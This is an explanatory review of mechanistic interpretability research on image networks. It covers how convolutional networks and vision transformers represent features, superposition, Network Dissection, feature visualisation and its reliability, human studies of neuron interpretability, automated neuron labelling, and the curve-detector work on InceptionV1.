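# Mechanistic interpretability of vision models: what is known about the internal features of image networks

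## What image networks compute and what counts as a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the signals and weights inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. A vision model takes in an image, a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and outputs a category, a score for how well the image matches a caption, or a list of numbers for other software to use. Engineers choose the architecture and the training objective, but training sets the model's millions of weights. Researchers can therefore list every arithmetic operation the network performs and still know rather little about what the intermediate numbers stand for.

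Much of the modern work on interpretability started with image networks. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2014 visualised the inside of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found edge detectors in its first layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Chris Olah and colleagues followed in 2020 with the circuits programme. They claimed that networks contain understandable features, that weights connect these into understandable circuits, and that both recur across networks. Attention then moved to language models. Joseph pointed out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that by 2024 research on other kinds of model lagged behind.

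### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter might cover 3 by 3 pixels across three colour channels, for 27 weights in all. The network places the filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant (the bias). It usually passes the sum through a threshold function, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It repeats this across the image to produce a map, called a channel, of how well each place matched the filter. A layer with 64 filters outputs 64 channels. Each 3-by-3 filter in the next layer spans all 64, so it has 576 weights.

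A channel applies the same filter at every position, so one that detects a left-facing curve detects it anywhere in the picture. Researchers therefore usually count the whole channel as one neuron. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the original image that can affect a single one of its output values, and it limits what the neuron can detect. The receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one 3-by-3 layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values widen it faster. A first-layer neuron cannot detect a dog's head because its receptive field covers only a few pixels.

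### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a network can classify images very well without relying on convolution. Their vision transformer cuts the picture into squares and handles the squares as a language model handles words. An image of $H \times W$ pixels cut into squares of side $P$ gives $HW/P^2$ of them: 196 for a 224-by-224 image and 16-pixel squares, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each square into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. It also prepends a CLS token, an extra vector with no square behind it, which collects information about the whole image. In a classifier the last layer reads only this token. (Some later models add register tokens, further vectors without a patch, as working space.)

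The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP block. An attention head moves information between tokens. It multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, compares each query with every key, and converts each query's comparisons into weights that sum to one. Each token receives the average of the values under its weights, multiplied by a fourth learned matrix. This lets a head carry evidence of a pointed ear to the CLS token from the patches that show the ear. With 32-pixel squares there are 49 patches and one CLS token, so each head's attention weights form a 50-by-50 grid. Any token can draw on any other, whereas in a typical language model a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The MLP block works on each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector, a nonlinear function acts on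 each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original width. The entries of the expanded vector are the block's neurons.

Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to whatever was there before. Writing $h_\ell$ for the tokens after layer $\ell$, Barez and colleagues give the rule as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

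The running sum $h$ is called the residual stream. The final CLS token is therefore its starting value plus one contribution from each head and each MLP block, and researchers can inspect these contributions separately. The equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each component. For a fixed image, it mostly reweights the terms.

### Training objectives

InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers introduced in 2014, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. The network outputs one score per category, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. None of the labels is for curves or fur, so any detector the network has for either developed during training because it helped to separate the categories.

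CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on pictures and their captions. Its image encoder and text encoder output vectors of the same length. For a batch of $N$ captioned pictures, training computes all $N^2$ similarities between image vectors and text vectors, then raises those of the $N$ matching pairs relative to those of the mismatched pairs. OpenAI trained some versions with a convolutional image encoder and others with a vision transformer. A caption can describe far more than a category name, and some researchers suspect that this gives CLIP cleaner internal features than an ordinary classifier. Joseph lists the idea as an unproven intuition.

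DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta AI (2023), learned by self-distillation, without labels or captions. Two copies of the network, the student and the teacher, receive different crops of the same picture, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights. Both copies could end up giving the same output for every image, so the method sharpens the teacher's outputs and balances them over many images. DINOv2 also hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those positions, so training rewards detailed patch tokens as well as a good summary in the CLS token.

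### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron is one output of a layer. For a given input, the values of all the neurons in a layer form an activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. The inner product of the activation vector with a direction is a single number, which researchers can study as they would the output of one neuron. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents with a neuron or a direction.

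The literature has not settled on a tighter definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but do not commit to any. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) require that a feature cannot be split into simpler independent factors, and they allow for features that no human could name. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and causally affect how the network handles it, so a direction that correlates with dogs is only a candidate feature until shown to have that causal effect.

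Whether single neurons deserve special attention depends on the layer. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. No such operation acts on the residual stream, so one could rotate it and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the network computes. There is therefore little reason to expect the 300th coordinate of a CLS token to mean anything on its own.

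Features need not correspond to individual neurons, even in a network with a privileged basis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components did better on two measures of completeness and in a study with human users. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models, MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The right unit of analysis probably has to be determined separately for each network.

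### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that activates for both cats and cars. A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly.

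*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case in which a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. The layer has two neurons and represents three features, say fur, wheels and text. Each feature has a direction of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two, so the inner product of any two different directions is cos 120° = −0.5. If an image contains only fur, at strength 1, the activation vector is the fur direction itself, and its inner products with the three directions are 1 for fur, −0.5 for wheels and −0.5 for text. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1 for fur and 0 for both wheels and text.

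The scheme depends on features seldom appearing together. If fur and wheels are both present at strength 1, the readout for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true value. If all three features are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as for an image with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two images apart from that vector.

Shi and colleagues calculate how rare features must be for sharing a dimension to reduce error. They use an even smaller case, with two features pointing in opposite directions in one dimension, each present independently with probability $p$. Reading both through a ReLU gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of $p$, so sharing the dimension is better whenever $p$ is below one half.

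Elhage and colleagues found that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, can arise from training alone. They trained small networks to compress synthetic features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the networks represented only as many as the layer had dimensions. As the features became rarer, the networks added extra ones, arranged in opposed pairs, triangles and pentagons. Networks without the ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the result extends to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) add in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most such studies assume features are rare and uncorrelated. In photographs, however, features such as fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together.

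Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. If each of two neurons stores one feature, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere with each other.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Together with superposition it gives the equation behind most current work on features:

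$$a = zD$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, with $n$ entries, $D$ is the dictionary, whose $K$ rows are the feature directions, and $z$ lists the $K$ feature strengths. There are more feature directions than dimensions in the layer ($K > n$), the directions are nearly orthogonal, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one image. In the fur, wheels and text example, $n$ is 2 and $K$ is 3, and the directions are far from orthogonal, with an inner product of −0.5. Large layers can fit many more nearly orthogonal directions. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.036.

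Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all concepts are best represented as directions in activation space, from a weak version, that only some are. The weak version is supported by linear classifiers that detect concepts from activations, and by steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a direction. Features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces are evidence against the strong version. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. They also warn that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features is weak evidence for superposition.

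### Kinds of evidence

The easiest way to gather evidence about a component is to run thousands of images through the network and look at those that activate it most strongly. This yields little more than a hypothesis, because properties often occur together in photographs. For example, a neuron that activates on huskies may be detecting the snow around them.

A linear probe makes the approach systematic. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations on labelled images, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present and easy to read out, but later layers may not use it. If it fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read. In the one-dimensional example of Shi and colleagues, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features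 are, but a readout with a ReLU explains about 95 percent when each feature appears in one image in twenty.

Interventions go further by testing causation. In an ablation, researchers remove a component's output or replace it with its average over many images. The average is often safer, since later layers may never have received an output of zero in training. If accuracy on dogs falls and accuracy on other classes doesn't, the component contributes to recognising dogs. A small fall is harder to interpret, because other components can compensate for the missing one.

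Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Joseph patched the output of attention head 4 in layer 11 at the CLS token, and the classifier's prediction switched from tabby cat to Border collie. On that input, the head's output was enough to decide between the two classes. Joseph left open whether the head plays the same role for other images of cats and dogs, and this kind of experiment does not show how the head computes its output.

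Researchers need a network's weights to explain how it computes a feature. A circuit is a part of the network, including its connections, that carries out one identifiable computation. Suppose a neuron reads from an eye detector and a snout detector, with positive weights for eyes above the snout and negative weights for eyes below it. These weights explain why the neuron responds to upright faces, and researchers can predict from them that it won't respond to an upside-down face, then test that prediction. An explanation that passes such tests is the strongest evidence available, but it is also the hardest to get because the earlier neurons must already have been identified. Superposition makes the weights harder to interpret, since a weight from a polysemantic neuron carries several features at once. In a transformer, the attention weights also change with every image, so no fixed number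 connects one patch to another.

A common way to test a proposed circuit is to remove or replace the rest of the network. The circuit is faithful if the network still performs the task almost as well. Shi and colleagues caution that a substitute can preserve the network's behaviour without reproducing its original computation. They reserve the top level of their six-level scale of claims about features for accounts that correctly predict how changes not used in building the account affect both the network's internals and its behaviour.

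## Describing a single neuron: labelled images, synthetic images and tests with people

Researchers need to know what a circuit's neurons respond to before they can read the circuit from a network's weights. Someone can describe a neuron by noting what its most activating images share, but a layer may have hundreds of neurons, and two people often describe the same neuron differently. Much of the work on single neurons has gone into making these descriptions quicker to produce and easier to check.

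### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human describer with a fixed collection of labelled images. They merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to animals, car parts and kinds of room. Most labels mark individual pixels, while textures and scenes apply to whole images. The method scores a neuron on how well its activation map outlines each concept:

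1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that neuron $k$ exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These form the neuron's mask, $M_k$.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels $L_c$ that carry the label $c$, using intersection over union (IoU).
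5. Give the neuron the label with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

IoU is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

In an invented dataset of 1,000 images, each 100 by 100 pixels, the threshold leaves the neuron active on about 50,000 of the 10 million pixels. These active pixels form the mask. Lamps cover 40,000 pixels, 15,000 of them inside the mask, so the IoU for lamps is 15,000 / (50,000 + 40,000 − 15,000) = 0.20. Ceilings cover 600,000 pixels, 20,000 of them inside the mask, so their IoU is 20,000 / 630,000, or about 0.03. The neuron gets the label "lamp" even though more of its active pixels lie on ceilings. Because the threshold fixes the size of the mask, the IoU for ceilings could not exceed 50,000 / 600,000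 = 0.083 even if every active pixel lay on a ceiling. The method favours concepts that cover about as much of the dataset as the mask does.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a label and the mask each covered 50,000 pixels, an overlap of about 3,850 pixels would be enough to pass. The cut-off is still far above chance, since a randomly scattered mask would score about 0.002 on the lamps. Real scores are mostly modest. The project page for *Network Dissection* shows 30 selected neurons from three networks, with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293.

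In their conference talk on *Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported on an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as "kitchen" and "coast". The training data had no labels for objects, but 81 of the 256 neurons in the network's last convolutional layer qualified as object detectors. These neurons covered 40 different objects, since several neurons can share a label.

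Bau and colleagues also asked crowdworkers whether each label described most of 15 highlighted image patches. They tested only neurons that people had already found interpretable, which were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer of a similar AlexNet. In that layer, the workers accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), gives separate acceptance rates for automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of 86 percent for scenes, 75 percent for objects and 39 percent for textures. Some disagreements arise because the method can only name concepts that are in Broden. For example, it labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal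 lines".

### Rotating the basis

An earlier study by Szegedy and colleagues had found that random combinations of neurons looked as meaningful as individual neurons. If that were true, a label for a single neuron would mean little. Bau and colleagues tested the claim by rotating the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They multiplied its 256 outputs by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, so that each new output was a mixture of all the old ones, and ran the same labelling procedure. The number of distinct concepts that the outputs matched fell by 80 percent. Partial rotations caused smaller losses.

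The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by $Q^T$. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's top layers on rotated and unrotated activations, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 51.7 and 51.9 percent. Classifying well therefore does not by itself produce interpretable neurons. This fits the idea that the neuron axes form a privileged basis. However, random directions are a weak comparison, and well-chosen directions might still be more interpretable than neurons.

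The number of labelled neurons also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues found more distinct concepts in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because one scene contains many objects. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of them, trained to colour black-and-white photographs, received no colour in its input and had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step that often speeds up training, considerably reduced the number of distinct concepts but slightly improved accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suspect it lets the network rotate its axes more freely during training.

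### Removing labelled neurons

A matching label doesn't show that the network uses the neuron. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this on VGG-16, a deeper scene classifier. They replaced the human pixel labels with a segmentation model that outlines 1,825 concepts and raised the share of positions counted as active to 1 percent. The 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

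A neuron can detect an object well even when its activations match the object's outline poorly. One neuron matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, but a threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

They then set neurons to zero and measured how well the network could still distinguish each scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four neurons whose removal reduced accuracy most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the 20 most important neurons cut it to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy across all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was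 still 77.7 percent. The other scene classes followed the same pattern on average.

These figures help with an older dispute. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier study in which removing neurons selective for a single class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other neurons, which suggested that selective neurons might not matter much. But overall accuracy averages over hundreds of classes, so it can hide the near-total loss of one. Bau and colleagues chose the important neurons on training images and measured the damage on separate images, so their result isn't circular. It doesn't show that the neurons' labels are exactly right, though, because a neuron that responds to bright slopes could be labelled "snow" and matter just as much for recognising ski resorts.

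### Feature visualisation

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labelled. Feature visualisation needs no labels, because it constructs an image that activates the neuron strongly. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace it to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed looking for the input

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$ and $\rho$ fixes the image's overall size as a vector, so that the search can't raise the activation merely by making every pixel value larger.

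The search uses gradient ascent. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the activation, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, while training uses similar derivatives to adjust the weights. For a convolutional channel, the search usually increases the activation across the whole map.

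Without further constraints, optimising an image to activate a neuron mostly produces noise. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues describe the results as a kind of optical illusion for networks, full of fine patterns that activate the neuron but don't occur in photographs. They don't fully know why these patterns form. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values seem to be part of the cause, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

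Researchers suppress the noise with regularisation, meaning extra constraints on the image, and Olah and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step, but they also weaken real edges. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. Learned priors use a second model, trained on real pictures, to keep the result realistic. They give the most photographic images, but make it hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second model. Separately, many implementations optimise the image's frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of raw pixels, which makes it much easier to produce a good image.

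The main argument for synthetic images is that they can isolate what causes a neuron to activate. An optimised image can show a dog's eyes without the rest of the dog.

A single optimised image can also mislead. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 whose image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. They then optimised several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to be responding mainly to fur. Photographs broadly agreed, and included a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. For another neuron the same method produced cats, foxes and cars, where a single image would have hidden the mixture. The added term can also introduce unrelated details of its own, including eyes. (Later work on CLIP used a variant, faceted feature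 visualisation, that steers each image towards a chosen theme such as faces or text.)

### Can visualisations be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. One construction starts with a feather neuron $F$ and a donut neuron $D$ in InceptionV1. It adds a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualisation, and a large constant $k$. The new neuron then works like this:

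$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

On a photograph $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals the feather neuron's activation. During visualisation $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and the search produces a donut. The classifier can easily tell the two cases apart because optimised images look unlike photographs at every step of the search. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every neuron in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a second method, they gave all 512 neurons in a layer of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

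These networks had been deliberately tampered with. Such tampering matters if a regulator wants to audit a company's model, but the results show little about ordinary networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. For each class, they compared the activations that a class visualisation caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of that class. A score of 1 means they were as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they were only as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored about 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

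They also proved that the most and least activating images allow very few conclusions about a neuron's response to other images. For any network, there is another with the same two extreme images and values but different behaviour in between. Someone who sees only the extremes can't guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint, or even that a new image's response will be in the upper or lower half of the range. Assuming that the function is convex or always increasing doesn't help. Such guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable.

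The theorems concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much more predictable than the worst network with the same extremes. The similarity test covered one visualisation method, on the output neurons of one network. We shouldn't expect an image of isolated fur to activate every early neuron that a whole dog does, but a lack of resemblance through two thirds of the network is hard to reconcile with the claim that visualisations show how the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualisations are useful for exploration, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend combining visualisations with real images, although they note that real images can be manipulated too.

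*VITAL* (2025) tries to improve the images by optimising each one so that the distribution of activations it produces inside the network matches that of real pictures. CLIP recognised these images more easily than those from earlier methods, and participants in two user studies also found them more understandable. This improvement does not affect the theorem about extremes, which applies to any method that works by maximising activation.

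### Experiments with people

If a visualisation explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which new images will activate the neuron. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activated an InceptionV1 neuron very strongly or very weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with photographs, which the researchers had included as a baseline. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. Both experts and lay people did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

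The test photographs, like the reference photographs, were extreme examples. This gave photographic references an advantage because participants could match the animals or settings they had just seen. Synthetic images were supposed to be better at isolating what causes a neuron to respond, but this task barely tests that.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore changed the task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They covered part of a photograph with a patch, in one of two places, and asked people which placement would change the neuron's activation more. To answer, people had to know which part of the picture the neuron was responding to. Synthetic images raised accuracy from 60 percent, with no reference images, to 68 percent. Other kinds of reference, including ordinary photographs, gave 66 to 67 percent, so synthetic images had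 no clear advantage even on the task best suited to them.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks of different designs and sizes using the task in which people choose between two photographs. They collected more than 120,000 responses on 767 neurons. Neither larger models nor larger training datasets made neurons easier to understand, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The experiment measures only how well people can predict extreme activations of individual neurons, so it would miss equally clear features that a newer network might have in directions that combine neurons.

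In 2024 Zimmermann and colleagues automated the measurement by replacing the participant with an image-similarity model, which compares each new photograph with the two sets of reference images and chooses accordingly. The resulting scores correlated well with those from people, and the team applied the method to more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. Models with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable neurons. Like the participants, the similarity model is shown only images from the extremes of a neuron's activation range, so a neuron could score well and still respond to something quite different at intermediate activations.

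### Writing labels automatically

A high score in these experiments tells researchers that a neuron is predictable without telling them what it detects. To get a description in words, Hernandez and colleagues developed MILAN (2022). They trained it on descriptions that people had written for image regions, and it describes the regions where a neuron is most active. Among candidate descriptions $d$ for a set of regions $R$, it looks for a high value of

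$$\log p(d \mid R) - \log p(d).$$

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any neuron. "Animal" may be a likely description of a set of dog faces, but it is also a common description overall, so a more specific phrase can score higher.

CLIP-Dissect (2023), by Oikarinen and Weng, does not need written descriptions of neurons. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method records a neuron's activation on each image in a collection and uses CLIP to calculate how well each image matches each word in a list. It then picks the word whose pattern of matches is most similar to the pattern of activations. If a neuron is active on the first and third of five images, and CLIP matches "striped" to the same two, "striped" is a good candidate. The word list can be any length, and nobody has to outline anything in the images. But CLIP scores whole images here, so if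 stripes always appear with zebras in the collection, the method cannot tell them apart.

MAIA (2024), from Shaham and colleagues, tries to determine by experiment which of two features that often occur together, such as stripes and zebras, activates a neuron. It gives a vision-language model tools to find the neuron's most activating images, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. The model might generate a striped shirt and a zebra without stripes, then revise its description according to which one activates the neuron. On artificial neurons with known behaviour, its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts. These experiments show what in the input activates the neuron, but not how the neuron affects later parts of the network.

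MICLIP uses both the network's input and its output to label neurons. It trains a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's embedding space. For each training image, the map learns to place the activations near CLIP's vectors for the image and for the name of the class that the network predicted, whether or not the prediction was right. To label a neuron, MICLIP sets all other activations in the layer to zero, applies the map, and finds the concept whose CLIP vector points in the most similar direction. Training captures only correlations, so the causal evidence has to come from interventions afterwards.

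### Scoring a label

Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so researchers often test labelling methods on the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. Shi, Yang and colleagues did this with ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the possible labels. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect named 95.6 percent of the neurons correctly and MICLIP named all of them. But choosing the class whose images activated the neuron most strongly was correct for 99.4 percent, so this version of the test is nearly saturated. MICLIP was also trained on the predicted class names. With the 20,000 most common English words as candidates, the average CLIP similarity between the chosen word and the true class name was 0.81 for MICLIP and 0.79 for CLIP-Dissect. Success on output neurons may not carry over to hidden ones, which can be polysemantic and have no single correct label.

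The scores may also be unreliable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts many of them into one framework, which covers neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features, and checks whether scores change when the concept labels change drastically. Many commonly used scores did not change, so a good result on one of them is weak evidence that the description is right.

Interventions avoid relying on a similarity score. For each ImageNet class, Shi, Yang and colleagues had each method choose the five most relevant neurons in a late hidden layer, then doubled their activations or set them to zero. If a method has found the right neurons, doubling them should raise accuracy and removing them should lower it. The changes, in percentage points, were as follows:

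| Method | ResNet-50, doubled | ResNet-50, removed | ViT-B/16, doubled | ViT-B/16, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | +0.78 | −2.95 | +0.35 | −0.37 |
| CLIP-Dissect | +3.05 | −12.31 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| MICLIP | +5.32 | −17.24 | +0.18 | −0.04 |

In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, removing the neurons chosen by MICLIP clearly reduced accuracy the most. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, removing neurons had almost no effect, whichever method chose them. These neurons were single coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. When the same methods instead chose five sparse autoencoder features in the transformer, removing them cut accuracy by 27.8 points for CLIP-Dissect and 32.0 for MICLIP. For the transformer, whether the methods labelled coordinates or sparse autoencoder features made far more difference than which method was used.

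Even a large effect leaves some doubt about the label. Doubling a neuron that pushes every image towards "dog" would improve accuracy on dogs but cause more cats to be misclassified as dogs, so a convincing test also has to report the effect on other classes. Shi, Yang and colleagues also trained a version of MICLIP on predicted class names alone, without the images. The neurons it found in ResNet-50 had slightly larger effects than those found by the full method, at +5.71 and −17.98 points. But when they used it to find neurons in CLIP for textures outside its training classes, doubling those neurons lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average, with wide variation between runs. Doubling the neurons found by the full method raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

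## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In 2020 and 2021, a team at OpenAI, including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, produced the most complete explanation so far of how an image network's weights compute a feature. They spent months studying ten neurons in InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves, then wrote a replacement for them by hand.

### Three claims about networks

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out the three claims of the circuits programme: people can understand a network's features, they can also understand the circuits connecting those features, and both recur across networks and tasks. The paper calls these claims speculative and compares them with three that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

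Researchers disagreed about whether networks contain understandable features. Some thought that image networks mostly pick up texture and local patterns, and that their colleagues had misread the neurons that looked meaningful. Curves made a good test case because they fall between edges, which nearly everyone agreed networks detect, and ears or faces, which many doubted they detect. Curves are also easy to draw, so experimenters can make as many as they need. The neurons thought to detect curves are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace their inputs back to the image.

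### What the neurons respond to

The ten neurons are in mixed3b, which the team counts as the fifth layer. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. The team excluded neurons that combine curves into circles or spirals.

Describing these ten neurons as a family of curve detectors involves several claims, and no single experiment tests them all. Curves must cause each neuron to activate, rather than something that often appears alongside them. Each neuron should respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and should have no important second function. The team also claimed that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

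Feature visualisation tests whether curves cause these neurons to activate. Optimising an image to activate one of the neurons produced curves every time, even when the team added a term that rewarded differences between the images. Since the optimisation adds only what raises the activation, the curves can't be there by coincidence. This is good evidence against a neuron that responds equally strongly to curves and to something unrelated, but it doesn't show what the neuron does at lower activations. Geirhos and colleagues later made this limitation precise with their theorems about extreme images.

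Researchers looked at natural images across the full activation range of neuron 379 in the layer, which was active in only 11 percent of cases. They examined its value before the ReLU, which shows how far below zero an inactive neuron is. The highest values came from curves that resembled the visualisation, and weakly positive values from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

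Someone who already believes that a neuron detects curves may find curves in any picture. So, without seeing the activations, one member of the team sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The neuron's activations differed clearly between these categories. Still, the neuron activated for quite a few images in which he had seen no curve.

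The team examined these images with attribution. A neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives its contribution. Visualising the contributions revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed in many of the images. Clocks were common among the images that activated the neuron most, but attribution showed that the contributions came from the curves in the pictures, so the neuron was not a clock detector. Using attribution to explain away exceptions carries some risk, though. If researchers look for a hidden curve whenever a label doesn't match the neuron's activation, they will find fewer counterexamples than if they had left the labels alone.

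Strong activations are also very rare. When neuron 379 is active, it is usually only weakly active, and weak activations are much harder to classify. The team therefore weighted each activation level by how much it adds to the neuron's average output. A value of 10 at one position in 100 adds as much as a value of 1,000 at one position in 10,000. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's output. The team attributed the other 45 percent to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the neuron. That may well be right, but 45 percent is a lot to explain this way, so the claim that the neuron has no second function is the weakest of the set.

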